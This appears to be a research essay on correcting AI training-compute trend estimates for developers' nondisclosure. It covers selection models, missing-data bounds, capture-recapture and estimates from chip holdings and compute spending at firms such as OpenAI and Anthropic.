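*Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) is the most careful treatment of selection in a neighbouring field. Algorithmic progress means getting the same performance from less compute or data. Researchers estimate it by comparing models across years, but developers choose how much data to use after seeing how good their algorithms are. If developers with better algorithms use more data, part of the algorithms' benefit is attributed to data and the estimate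 of progress is too low. If they use less, the estimate is too high. In Whitfill's simulations, true progress of 45% a year appeared as 16.5% when the correlation between algorithm quality and dataset size was 0.5, and as 93% when it was −0.5.

Whitfill's note gives no corrected growth rate, since nobody knows the correlation, but it gives the direction of the error under each assumption. It also suggests looking for experiments or for events that changed developers' compute without changing their algorithms. A similar event could help with disclosure. If a new law forced some developers to publish figures regardless of size, their earlier nondisclosure would be easier to interpret.

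### What carries over

The antidepressant studies show the value of listing trials before their results are known. The FDA's files exposed a bias that funnel plots for the same drugs had missed, and finding it required no model of why companies published some trials and not others. A registry of training runs would expose reporting bias in compute trend estimates in the same way.

A list of known models is useful even when some compute figures are missing. Andrews and Kasy distinguish between truncated data, in which unpublished studies leave no trace, and censored data, in which analysts know that a study exists but not what it found. The compute of a secret run is truncated, while a withheld figure for a public model is censored. With censored data, the analyst can include the number of missing figures in the likelihood. In the weight-function example, if developers always disclose the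 compute of runs below 10²⁶ FLOP, about 12 of 100 known models would lack figures. With no selection, none would, so the count can distinguish selection from no selection. It can't if developers also withhold figures for smaller runs at an unknown rate, because withholding 12% of figures regardless of run size would leave the same number missing.

Writing down the weight function w(y) is worthwhile even when nobody can estimate it. The claim that "secrecy makes the trend too low" doesn't specify which runs developers hide or whether their habits are changing. An analyst who writes down w(y) has to specify both, and other analysts can then replace the assumptions they find implausible.

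Mathur and VanderWeele treat the selection ratio, η, as unknown and ask how large it would have to be to overturn a conclusion. In medicine, η is how many times more likely a significant positive result is to be published than any other result. For each value of η, the analyst multiplies the weight of the less favoured studies, those without a significant positive result, by η and recalculates the average. In the worst case, only the less favoured studies count. In a meta-analysis of 75 studies on violent video games and aggression, the pooled correlation was 0.15, and the 27 less favoured studies alone still gave 0.08, so publication bias of this kind, however strong, could not explain the whole association.

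The same calculation works for compute. Suppose that 200 disclosed runs include 191 below 10²⁶ FLOP, with an average log₁₀ of 25.36, and nine above it, with an average of 26.26. Let η now be how many times likelier developers are to disclose a run below the threshold:

corrected average = (191 × 25.36 + η × 9 × 26.26) ÷ (191 + η × 9)

The typical run is 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP if η is 1, 3.2 × 10²⁵ if η is 4, and 4.4 × 10²⁵ if η is 10. The analyst has to assume that the nine disclosed large runs resemble the hidden ones, but not that the distribution is normal. If developers had disclosed no large runs, the analyst would have none to reweight.

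An analyst can calculate how much secrecy it would take to hide a given difference in growth rates. Suppose that the training compute of disclosed models grows 4x a year for six years, starting from full disclosure. If true growth were 5x, the average for all models would end up (5 ÷ 4)⁶, or about 3.8, times the average for disclosed models. If developers withheld half of all figures by then, the withheld models would need to use about 15 times as much compute as the disclosed ones. A gap that large is conceivable between leading closed models and open ones, since Grok 4 used about 150 times as much compute as DeepSeek-V3. It is less likely for the typical withheld model, because many withheld models were never near the frontier.

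Judging what is plausible is easier in medicine, where past cases provide a guide. Mathur and VanderWeele estimated η in 58 meta-analyses and found an average of 1.17. They put the 95th percentile at 3.5 overall, and at nearly 10 in a collection on developmental psychology. No comparable benchmark exists for AI developers. Building one would require compute figures for runs that developers had once withheld, covering enough companies and years to show how those runs differed from the ones disclosed at the time.

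## Corrections from missing-data statistics

Survey researchers and epidemiologists often have a complete list of people but lack measurements for some of them, much as a database can list an AI model without its training compute. Some of their methods produce a single corrected number, but these require information about disclosure that nobody has for recent closed models. Analysts can already use other methods, which produce a range.

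### Inverse-probability weighting

Inverse-probability weighting lets each disclosed model stand in for similar models without a figure. If a quarter of the models of some kind have figures, each of those counts four times:

corrected average = sum of (y ÷ p) ÷ sum of (1 ÷ p)

Here y is a disclosed model's log₁₀ compute and p is the chance that a model like it has a compute figure. Both sums only cover disclosed models.

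Costa's audit of 62 AI systems provides values of p for a simple test. All 35 open systems have compute figures, so their p is 1. Only 8 of the 27 closed systems do, so their p is 8/27 and each of those 8 gets a weight of 27/8, or about 3.4. If the open systems averaged 24.0 on the log scale and the disclosed closed ones averaged 25.5, the unweighted average would be 24.28 (1.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP) and the weighted average would be 24.65 (4.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP).

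Researchers running a random survey set each person's chance of entering the sample, but developers decide which compute figures become public, so an analyst has to estimate p from recorded facts such as the release date and whether the weights are public. Weighting then removes the bias only if the figures are missing at random, which here means that the 8 closed systems with figures resemble the 19 without. Manski (2026) argues in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* that this assumption is rarely credible outside an ideal randomised experiment.

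Weighting also requires p to be above zero for every kind of model, a condition called positivity, because otherwise some kinds have no disclosed models to stand in for the rest. The calculation above hides a violation by putting closed systems from all years in one group. None of the closed 2026 releases in Costa's sample has a compute figure, so grouping the systems by year would leave a group with no disclosed models. *Using inverse probability of censoring weighting to estimate hypothetical estimands* explains that a larger sample can fill a group that is empty by chance, but not one that a rule keeps empty. Collecting more models therefore won't help if closed developers have stopped publishing compute altogether.

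Zivich, Shook-Sa and colleagues (2026) faced the same problem in *Accounting for Missing Data in Public Health Research*, where they estimated the average systolic blood pressure of Americans aged 2 to 17 from a survey that measured nobody under 8. The children with measurements averaged 104.7. Extending the straight-line relationship between age and blood pressure down to age 2 lowered the estimated average for the full age range to 101.6, and filling the gap with published data on young children lowered it to 100.5.

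A compute analyst has similar options. Ending the trend in 2025 avoids the empty group but leaves current growth unmeasured. Extending the earlier growth of closed models into 2026 assumes the rate that the analyst wants to measure. The third option is to use outside evidence, such as data on chips and spending. Zivich and colleagues tested their outside data on ages 8 to 17, for which they also had measurements. An analyst could test hardware-based estimates the same way on runs with published compute.

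Values of p just above zero are also a problem, because they give a few models very large weights. *Observed Clinical and Operational Factors Are Associated with Biomarker Test Utilization* gives an example from hospital records. Among patients whose doctors had ordered a certain heart test, 8.01% tested positive. Weighting them to represent all patients raised the rate to 11.06%, with one weight as high as 36. Capping the most extreme weights lowered the rate to 8.61%, which removed most of the correction.

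### Heckman's two-equation model

In the 1970s the economist James Heckman proposed a correction for data that are missing not at random. Applied to compute, it has one equation for the size of a run and another for disclosure:

log₁₀(compute) = a + b × year + ε

disclosure score = c + d × year + g × Z + u

A figure is public if the score is above zero. The random terms ε and u have normal distributions and may be correlated. If developers tend to withhold unusually large runs, a high ε usually comes with a low u. Z is an instrument, a variable that affects disclosure but is unrelated to compute after controlling for the other recorded facts. The analyst must know Z for every model on the list, including those without public figures.

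Heckman showed that, in this model:

average of disclosed models = true average + s × λ(p)

Here, s measures how strongly the two random terms move together and is negative if developers tend to hide large runs. The correction term λ depends only on the chance of disclosure. It is 0.80 when developers disclose half of their figures and 0.35 when they disclose 80%, and it approaches zero as disclosure becomes complete.

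Suppose a research group asks a random half of all developers for their compute figures. In that half, 80% of models end up with a public figure, and those figures average 25.4 on the log scale. In the other half, 50% do, and they average 25.2. Chance aside, both halves have the same true average, which gives two equations:

25.4 = true average + s × 0.35

25.2 = true average + s × 0.80

The solution is s = −0.44 and a true average of 25.56 in log₁₀ FLOP, or 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The disclosed models average 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the half that received requests and 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the other half. More disclosure revealed larger runs, and the statistical model extends that pattern to full disclosure.

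*Using Instruments for Selection to Adjust for Selection Bias in Mendelian Randomization* (Gkatzionis, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues, 2022) describes an alternative that relaxes the assumption of normal distributions. It assumes that the average difference between disclosed and withheld models is the same in both halves. The disclosed average is then below the true average by that difference times the share withheld. In the example, this gives a true average of 25.53, almost the same as Heckman's.

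Both answers would be imprecise. With 20 models in each half and a standard deviation of 0.5 among the disclosed figures, the alternative method's 95% interval would extend by a factor of about 3 in each direction, even if the analyst knew the disclosure rates exactly. Gkatzionis and colleagues also found large standard errors in some of their simulations.

Without an instrument, the model has to rely on the curvature of λ, and *Copula based generalized additive models with non-random sample selection* (2015) notes that λ is often close to a straight line in practice. This is a particular problem for estimating growth rates, because a steady rise in λ is hard to distinguish from a change in the growth of compute itself. For example, if disclosure fell from 80% to 30% over six years in equal steps, λ would be 0.35, 0.50, 0.64, 0.80, 0.97 and 1.16 in successive years. *Point-Identifying Semiparametric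 Sample Selection Models with No Excluded Variable* (2025) proposes models that need no instrument but rely on other assumptions about how selection works.

HIV surveys show how much a corrected estimate can depend on the choice of instrument and model. People who refuse an HIV test may be more likely to be infected than those who take one. *Using interviewer random effects to remove selection bias from HIV prevalence estimates* uses the interviewer's identity as the instrument, because the survey's design largely determines who interviews whom. In *Accounting for non-response bias using participation incentives and survey design*, 27% of the women who took a test had HIV. Corrected estimates ranged from 33% to 39%, depending on whether the instrument was the interviewer, a food voucher or both, and on how the model linked the two random terms. With the voucher alone and normal distributions,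 the 95% interval ran from 23% to 42%, which includes the uncorrected 27%.

### Possible instruments for compute disclosure

*Correcting for selection bias in HIV prevalence estimates* recommends selection models when many values are missing, they are probably not missing at random, and a plausible instrument exists. Compute data meet the first two conditions but lack a plausible instrument. An analyst can test whether a candidate instrument affects disclosure, but not whether it is unrelated to the compute of models that have no reported figures.

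A new disclosure law is an obvious candidate. However, compute grows about fivefold a year, or 0.7 log units, so models released a year after a law takes effect would be much larger anyway, which would obscure the difference of 0.2 in the example above. Comparing developers inside and outside the law's reach would help only if compute would otherwise have grown equally fast in both groups. Manski calls this kind of parallel-trends assumption questionable.

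Laws with compute thresholds have a more basic flaw, since a model's own compute determines whether the law covers it. Anthropic, for example, has proposed lowering the regulatory threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP. According to IT之家, Sam McCandlish said the change might affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because the company thinks it trains more efficiently than they do. The newly covered models would still differ from the rest in compute, the quantity being estimated. The change would also supply usable data only if developers had to publish their figures, since confidential reports to a regulator would add nothing to the public database.

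A request from a transparency survey is a better candidate. The Foundation Model Transparency Index's 2024 request led several developers to publish their compute or hardware for the first time, so requests can affect disclosure. But the index team chose prominent companies, which tend to train larger models, and those companies then decided whether to take part. A developer with an unusually large run may be the one that declines. The 2025 edition also scored only 13 companies, and one company's policy can determine disclosure for all of its models.

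Sending requests to a random half of developers would prevent bias in who gets asked. But the leading closed developers might still not answer, and the correction would then be based on the smaller companies that did. Manski similarly criticizes economists who estimate a treatment's effect only for the people whose treatment an instrument changes.

When a conference starts requiring authors to report their hardware, the rule affects disclosure but probably has little influence on how much compute they use. Such rules may be the cleanest instrument available, but they too cover only academic papers, not the leading commercial models.

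### Capture-recapture

Weighting and Heckman's model both start from a list of known models. Capture-recapture estimates how many are missing from the list. Ecologists catch some animals, mark and release them, and then count how many animals in a second catch carry marks. With two lists of models in place of two catches, the estimate is:

total = (length of list A × length of list B) ÷ number on both

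If one list has 40 models, another has 30 and 24 appear on both, the estimated total is 50. The second list contains 24 of the first list's 40 models, or 60%. If it also contains 60% of all models, then its 30 models are 60% of a total of 50. The two lists together contain 46 different models, so an estimated four are on neither.

*Generating contingency tables with fixed marginal probabilities and dependence structures* (2023) sets out the assumptions. The population must not change while the lists are being compiled, the analyst must match entries perfectly, and being on one list must not affect a model's chance of being on the other. At least one list must also be equally likely to include every model.

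Lists of AI models are unlikely to meet these conditions. Curators copy from one another and check the same leaderboards, and famous models are easy for everyone to find. Suppose there are 100 models, 40 prominent and 60 obscure, and each of two lists independently includes 90% of the prominent ones and 10% of the obscure ones. Each list would have 42 models, and on average 33 would appear on both, so the estimated total would be 42 × 42 ÷ 33, or about 53. The lists already name 51 different models, so the estimate accounts for only two or three of the 49 missing models.

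Separating prominent and obscure models would fix the estimate in theory, but the two lists would share an average of only 0.6 obscure models, and the formula would divide by zero whenever they shared none. *On the Estimation of Population Size from a Dependent Triple Record System* (2019) notes that unequal chances of inclusion cause no bias if they affect only one of two otherwise independent lists. A better design could therefore use a random sample of public model repositories as one list to estimate how many open models above 10²³ FLOP a curated database has missed.

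Where no such sample exists, the analyst can vary the assumed dependence between the lists, as *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (2021) does. The odds ratio measures how much higher the odds are that a model is on one list if it is on the other, and a value of 1 means the lists are independent. The estimated number of models on neither list is the estimate under independence multiplied by the odds ratio. For the lists of 40 and 30, an odds ratio of 5 raises the number on neither from 4 to 20 and the total to 66, while an odds ratio of 10 raises the total to 86.

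No version of capture-recapture can count runs that had no chance of appearing on either list, such as those of a secret programme. *Dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys* (2020) points out that, without further assumptions, the number on neither list could be any whole number from zero upwards. The method also estimates only the number of models, so it can't correct a growth rate unless the analyst knows how large the missing ones are.

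### Manski's bounds

Manski's approach begins by assuming nothing about the missing figures. The lowest possible share of models above a threshold is found by assuming that every model with a missing figure falls below it, and the highest by assuming that they all fall above it.

Suppose that 2 of the 8 closed systems with figures in Costa's sample exceed 10²⁶ FLOP. The true share among all 27 closed systems is then between:

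2 ÷ 27 = 7% and (2 + 19) ÷ 27 = 78%

The gap between these bounds always equals the share of missing figures, here 19 ÷ 27, or 70%. A sample ten times as large with the same disclosure rate would have equally wide bounds. An analyst who assumed the figures were missing at random would report 2 out of 8, or 25%.

Partial disclosures narrow the bounds even when they give no figure for any single system. Suppose that six of the 19 systems are Claude models from 2026. Anthropic has stated that most of the year's Claude models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP. If that also holds for these six, at least four of them would be below the threshold, and the upper bound would fall to 17 ÷ 27, or 63%. According to backslashN, Anthropic clarified that its statement includes the compute used for reinforcement learning, so it covers total training compute.

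To bound average compute, the analyst also has to set a minimum and a maximum value for compute. A share can't go below 0% or above 100%, but compute has no natural maximum, and *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) notes that worst-case bounds don't work for unbounded quantities. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies* (2023) shows how to calculate the bounds by filling every gap with the lowest possible value and taking the average, then repeating with the highest.

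If the 8 disclosed closed systems average 25.5 on the log scale, and each of the other 19 took between 10²⁴ and 10²⁸ FLOP, the average for all 27 is between:

(8 × 25.5 + 19 × 24) ÷ 27 = 24.44 and (8 × 25.5 + 19 × 28) ÷ 27 = 27.26

In FLOP, the range runs from 2.8 × 10²⁴ to 1.8 × 10²⁷, a factor of about 650. Chip counts for each developer would allow a separate ceiling for each model. If the hardware limits ten of the 19 models to 10²⁶ FLOP and the other nine to 10²⁷, the upper bound falls to 26.19 on the log scale, or 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The bounds are then a factor of 55 apart, which is still wide, but narrowing them this way requires only chip counts and no assumption about why developers did not disclose their compute.

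The calculation treats the disclosed figures as exact. If they are estimates that could be off by a factor of 3 or 10, the true range is wider, and a model listed just above 10²⁶ FLOP may fall below that threshold.

### Tipping-point analysis

An analyst can assume a specific difference between withheld and disclosed models and then vary it. This approach falls between assuming nothing about the missing figures and assuming that they are missing at random. In a pattern-mixture model, which treats the two groups separately, the analyst predicts each missing figure from the disclosed models and multiplies the prediction by a factor k. A k of 3, for example, means that withheld models are three times as large as predicted, and a k below 1 means that they are smaller. In a tipping-point analysis, the analyst refits the trend for many values of k and reports the value at which a conclusion changes.

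The blood-pressure study is a simple example of this. Zivich and colleagues plotted how the overall average changed, from 92.7 to 109.9, as the assumed average for ages 2 to 7 rose from 70 to 120. The uncorrected result of 104.7 is right only if the youngest children averaged about 105, as high as the older ones. Blood pressure rises with age, so the uncorrected result is hard to defend.

For a growth rate, take ten models a year from 2021 to 2026 and let the share with withheld figures go from 0% to 10%, 20%, 40%, 60% and finally 80%. The disclosed models grow 4x a year, which is a slope of 0.602 on the log scale. The analyst places each missing model on this line, shifts it by log₁₀(k) and fits a new line to all 60. The withheld share rises by an average of 0.163 a year, so:

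new slope = 0.602 + 0.163 × log₁₀(k)

| Size of withheld models relative to prediction (k) | Growth per year |
| --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 2.7x |
| ⅓ | 3.3x |
| 1 | 4.0x |
| 3 | 4.8x |
| 3.9 | 5.0x |
| 10 | 5.8x |

A conclusion that compute grows less than 5x a year holds as long as withheld models are less than 3.9 times as large as predicted. A conclusion that it grows more than 3x a year would fail only if withheld models were less than about a sixth of their predicted size.

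Whether 3.9 is a plausible value depends on the prediction. A run of 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP is eight times as large as predicted if the prediction is 10²⁵, based on the trend in mostly open models, but about a quarter as large if the prediction is 3 × 10²⁶, Vladimir Nesov's original guess for Anthropic's Opus 4 series. An analyst therefore has to publish the prediction method along with k.

A single k also assumes that the size difference stays the same over time. If developers withhold half of their figures every year, a constant k has no effect on growth, but a k that rises steadily from 1 to 4 over the six years changes growth from 4x to 4.6x. In the example from the table, letting k take any value from 0.1 to 10 in each year separately gives growth of 2.6x to 6.2x. This range is only slightly wider than the 2.7x to 5.8x for a constant k, because most of the missing figures are from the last two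 years.

The filled-in compute values also need random scatter around the trend line. Without it, they fit the line more closely than real data would, which makes the confidence interval too narrow.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* uses a simpler check that is the closest the compute literature comes to a tipping-point analysis. It drops third-party guesses for closed models and still finds that scaling was the main source of progress at the frontier. A tipping-point analysis would also have shown how wrong those guesses would need to be to overturn the finding.

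### A range or a single corrected line

Manski's case for ranges rests on what he calls the law of decreasing credibility, which says that stronger assumptions make a conclusion less credible. People who disagree about why developers withhold information can still agree on the bounds of 7% and 78%. To accept a single corrected trend line, they would first have to agree on a disclosure mechanism, and the line's narrow confidence interval would reflect sampling error but not uncertainty about that mechanism.

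Critics usually object that such ranges are too wide to use. The statistician William Cochran helped propose a worst-case analysis for surveys in 1954 but, as Manski recounts, later decided that the resulting ranges were too wide to be useful. From a range of 7% to 78%, a regulator can't tell whether most closed systems exceed 10²⁶ FLOP, but can conclude that at least one in twenty does. Wide ranges also let advocates quote whichever end suits them. The limits on k are a judgement too, so a range from k = ⅓ to k = 3 may look more objective than it is.

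Forecasters have a better reason to want a single line, because they need a starting point for projections. But people can make decisions from a range. Manski recommends minimax regret, which means choosing the option with the smallest worst-case loss compared with the best choice in hindsight. Suppose a regulator is hiring staff to oversee the closed systems above 10²⁶ FLOP, and knows only that there are between 2 and 21. If the loss is one unit for each system overestimated and three for each system underestimated, the regulator should plan for 16 or 17. Planning for 16 loses 14 units if there are 2 systems and 15 if there are 21. Planning for 17 loses 15 units if there are 2 systems and 12 if there are 21. Any other whole number could lose more than 15.

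A sensible report on compute growth would include the trend line for k = 1 as a reference, the range of trends within stated limits on k, and the tipping point for each important conclusion. Calling any of these lines "corrected" would claim too much as long as recent closed models lack compute figures and nobody has a good instrument.

Ranges are also easy to combine. Manski gives the example of three clinicians whose patients have survival rates within 40–70%, 20–60% and 50–100%. If the true rate is the same for all three, it must be between 50% and 60%. The same logic applies to different evidence about one training run. If a developer's chips imply between 2 × 10²⁵ and 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and its spending implies between 8 × 10²⁵ and 9 × 10²⁶, the run took between 8 × 10²⁵ and 4 × 10²⁶. If the two ranges didn't overlap, at least one would be wrong.

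## Estimating unreported compute from chips and spending

A developer can keep a training run secret, but the run still requires chips, a data centre and money. Investors, suppliers and customs offices have records of these, so an analyst can estimate a developer's total computing power without knowing about any particular run. That total puts an upper limit on the size of a hidden run, but it is much less useful for estimating the run's actual size, because developers rarely disclose how they divide their chips between training, experiments and customers.

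Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* describes how the institute estimates chip numbers from earnings reports, company disclosures, analyst coverage and press reports. The data cover five chip designers, starting in 2022 for Nvidia and in 2023 or 2024 for Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. Since October 2026, Epoch AI has also used customs records to estimate each country's share of the world's AI chips.

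### A hardware ceiling

Suppose an analyst knows that a developer has 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Each has a peak speed of 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and 100 days is 8.64 million seconds. At 40% utilisation, the most the developer could do in that time is:

100,000 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP

This ceiling depends on the assumed run length, arithmetic precision and number of sites. A run of 165 days would raise it to 5.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Using 8-bit arithmetic as well, which doubles the H100's peak speed, would raise it to 1.1 × 10²⁷. Adding a second site of the same size would bring it to 2.3 × 10²⁷, almost seven times the original figure, with no change in the chip count at the first site.

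The true figure can also be far below the ceiling. Reinforcement learning uses chips inefficiently because the model must generate many answers before it can learn from them. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assume 15–35% utilisation for pretraining and 5–20% for reinforcement learning, though their appendix uses 1–10% for reinforcement learning. At 10% utilisation, the 100,000 chips would perform only 8.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days.

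Epoch AI used this kind of evidence for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025. It estimated, partly from satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Goodyear, Arizona, that OpenAI trained the model on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. At 40% utilisation, the low ends of both ranges give 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the high ends give 5.6 × 10²⁶. This estimate is too imprecise for a trend line, but the whole range is far above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

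### From one cluster to a whole company

OpenAI has disclosed the total power capacity of its data centres, 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. The amount of computing this supports depends on the chips. According to Epoch AI, an H100 needs about 1,450 watts, including its share of the surrounding equipment, while Nvidia's newer GB200 needs about 2,090 watts but has the computing power of 2.5 H100s. OpenAI's capacity could therefore run 1.3 million H100s, or enough GB200s to equal 2.3 million. Epoch assumes that OpenAI's mix of chips follows Nvidia's sales, and estimates the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s.

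Epoch also estimated 1.64 million H100-equivalents from OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion for 2025. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, when the spending method gives 506,000 and the power method gives 384,000.

The evidence on Anthropic is weaker. Its estimated capacity of 1.4 gigawatts comes from a memo that OpenAI, a competitor, wrote for its investors. That would be about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, yet Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, or paid less for it by using Amazon's and Google's chips.

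Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates for five leading developers. The last column below shows how much compute each could have put into a single 100-day training run using all its chips, at 40% utilisation and in 16-bit arithmetic.

| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90% interval | Ceiling for 100 days (FLOP) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 6.0 × 10²⁷ |
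| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 5.4 × 10²⁷ |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 4.1 × 10²⁷ |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 3.4 × 10²⁷ |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 2.1 × 10²⁷ |

Even the smallest of these ceilings is about four times the compute of Grok 4, the largest known run, so any of the five could have done a larger training run with the chips it already had.

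The ceilings also help show whether the largest runs have stopped growing or gone unreported. The projection from GPT-3 puts the largest run of November 2026 at roughly 2 × 10²⁷ or 10²⁸ FLOP, depending on the growth rate. If OpenAI's computing power kept growing fourfold a year, it would have doubled by mid-2026, doubling the ceiling to 1.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The smaller run would then have taken about a fifth of OpenAI's chips for 100 days. The larger one would have taken more than four-fifths, but in 2025 OpenAI needed about half of its compute for inference (running finished models for users). An unreported run of 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP is therefore quite possible, but one of 10²⁸ is unlikely unless the developer trained for longer or in 8-bit arithmetic.

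Chip totals are a poor way to find a secret programme because a record training run would need only about 1% of the world's installed chips. Repeating Grok 4's run in 100 days would take about 146,000 H100s under the same assumptions. Epoch AI estimates that buyers had installed the equivalent of about 16 million H100s by the end of 2025, or 12 million if installation takes longer than it assumes, and that the five developers together used less than half of them. The 90% interval for OpenAI alone is more than six times as wide as the number of H100s the run would need.

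### What final runs cost

Epoch AI compared OpenAI's total 2024 spending on research compute, including experiments, with the cost of its final training runs. According to documents OpenAI showed investors, the company spent $3 billion on training compute and $1.8 billion on inference, and booked a further $1 billion for research compute that it was spreading over "multiple years". Epoch guessed that this meant two years, so it added $2 billion to the training figure, for a total of $5 billion on research and development (R&D).

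The final training runs of OpenAI's released models cost about $480 million, or 9.6% of an estimated total of $5 billion. If OpenAI was spreading its research cost over four years, the same method gives a total of $7 billion and a share of 7%. If the $1 billion for research was the full cost for the year, the share is 12%.

The cost of the final runs is less certain than the total. GPT-4.5 probably accounts for most of that cost, and Epoch assumed that OpenAI paid $1.50 to $3 an hour for each chip. The estimate for GPT-4.5 alone ranges from $130 million (3% of R&D compute spending) with every input at its low end to $1.2 billion (24%) with every input at its high end.

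Denain and Wu found similar shares at two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which published their R&D compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026.

| Company | R&D compute spending | Share on final runs | R&D spending per dollar of final runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $10.40 |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $8.10 |
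| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $4.40 |

About 40% of MiniMax's final-run spending comes from a rough estimate for one video model, Hailuo 02. Without the Hailuo models, the company's share would be about 12%, which is too low because the R&D total still includes the work on them. Z.ai's total excludes hardware the company owns, so its true share may be lower than 12.3%.

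All three ratios in the last column are above the range of 1.2 to 4 that Cottier and colleagues gave for total development compute relative to the final run. One reason is that their estimate covers the work behind a single model, whereas these budgets include general research. Another is that the ratios compare dollars, and a dollar spent on experiments buys fewer operations because experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do. If final runs take 10% of spending at 35% utilisation and everything else runs at 20%, final runs account for 16% of the operations.

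An analyst who counted all of OpenAI's $5 billion as spending on final runs would overestimate their compute about tenfold. At $2 an hour and 40% utilisation, $5 billion would buy 3.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, while the $480 million for final runs would buy 3.4 × 10²⁶. OpenAI divided the $480 million among several models, so the overestimate for any single model would be larger.

### From spending growth to run growth

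Spending can still give a growth rate for final runs if the analyst knows how two other quantities change:

growth in final-run compute = growth in spending × change in the final-run share × change in operations per dollar

Each term is a yearly factor, and the share is the fraction of the spending measured in the first term that goes to final runs. Company-wide compute spending is the easiest figure to find, but it includes inference.

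| Compute spending | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | $0.43 billion | $2.5 billion | $6.8 billion | nearly $10 billion in the third quarter |
| OpenAI | | $6.8 billion | $16.3 billion | about $50 billion planned |

Josh You summarises these trends as growth of 4x a year for Anthropic and 3x for OpenAI. The pace has been uneven, especially at Anthropic, whose spending grew almost sixfold in 2024 and less than threefold in 2025. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending at a rate of close to $40 billion a year. The two companies' figures aren't fully comparable, because Anthropic pays for the compute that cloud companies use to sell access to its models, while OpenAI did not pay for such compute before 2026.

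Operations per dollar are harder to measure. Epoch has estimated that they improved by about 30% a year historically and 49% a year since 2023. But developers mostly rent their chips, and rental prices rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, which could cancel much of a year's improvement. The next table assumes an improvement of 30% a year.

| Final-run share of spending | Anthropic (spending up 4x) | OpenAI (spending up 3x) |
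| --- | --- | --- |
| Halves every two years | 3.7x | 2.8x |
| Stays the same | 5.2x | 3.9x |
| Doubles every two years | 7.4x | 5.5x |

The published growth rate for frontier training runs, about 5x a year, is well within this range, but so are rates different enough to make it seriously wrong. Spending data therefore can't be used to correct the trend unless we know how the final-run share is changing. That share has been estimated only once for OpenAI and once for each of two smaller companies, which isn't enough to show how it changes over time.

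The share of compute spending that goes to final training runs may be falling. R&D took about 74% of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 but only about half in 2025. Even if final runs kept their 9.6% of the R&D budget, their share of all compute spending would have dropped from 7% to 5%. Final-run compute would then have grown only about 2.1x that year, while OpenAI's total spending grew 2.4x.

AI tools may also be changing how developers use their research budgets. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive with AI has a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments. In the model Tadepalli uses, progress is proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times R&D compute to the power 0.45. Doubling labour alone raises progress by 46%, while doubling both raises it by 100%. If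 a company doubled its compute for experiments and left its final runs unchanged, a final-run share of 10% would fall to 5.3%.

Research at Anthropic provides indirect evidence for this. From August to October 2026, the evaluator METR examined whether AI was speeding up the company's research, and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. According to a summary by Globaia, METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause. This is consistent with Anthropic getting more from its research rather than from larger runs, but outsiders can't check the numbers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

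### What chip sales add

Worldwide chip sales are growing more slowly than either company's spending. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023. Counting chips would miss part of the growth, because newer ones are faster. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, for example, the number of Google's TPU chips shipped by the manufacturer Broadcom rose about 65%, but their combined computing power doubled.

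The largest developers have been able to expand their compute faster than the world total has grown because they started with a small share of it. OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's installed AI compute at the end of 2025. In an illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% and quadruple their compute each year while the world's triples. They would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% within five. After that, their growth would depend on how fast manufacturers could make chips.

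A single run is much further from that limit. If the largest run uses 1% of the world's chips and grows 5x a year while the stock of chips grows 3x a year, the largest run would need all of them after about nine years. Chip sales therefore can't show whether training runs grew 5x a year over the past few years.

### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

Spending on compute can rise while final training runs shrink. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that OpenAI's R&D compute spending rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, but GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5. With 30% more operations per dollar, a final run that kept the same share of the budget would have used 2.3 times as much compute. For GPT-5 to use less than GPT-4.5, its share of the 2025 budget must have been less than 43% of GPT-4.5's share of the 2024 budget.

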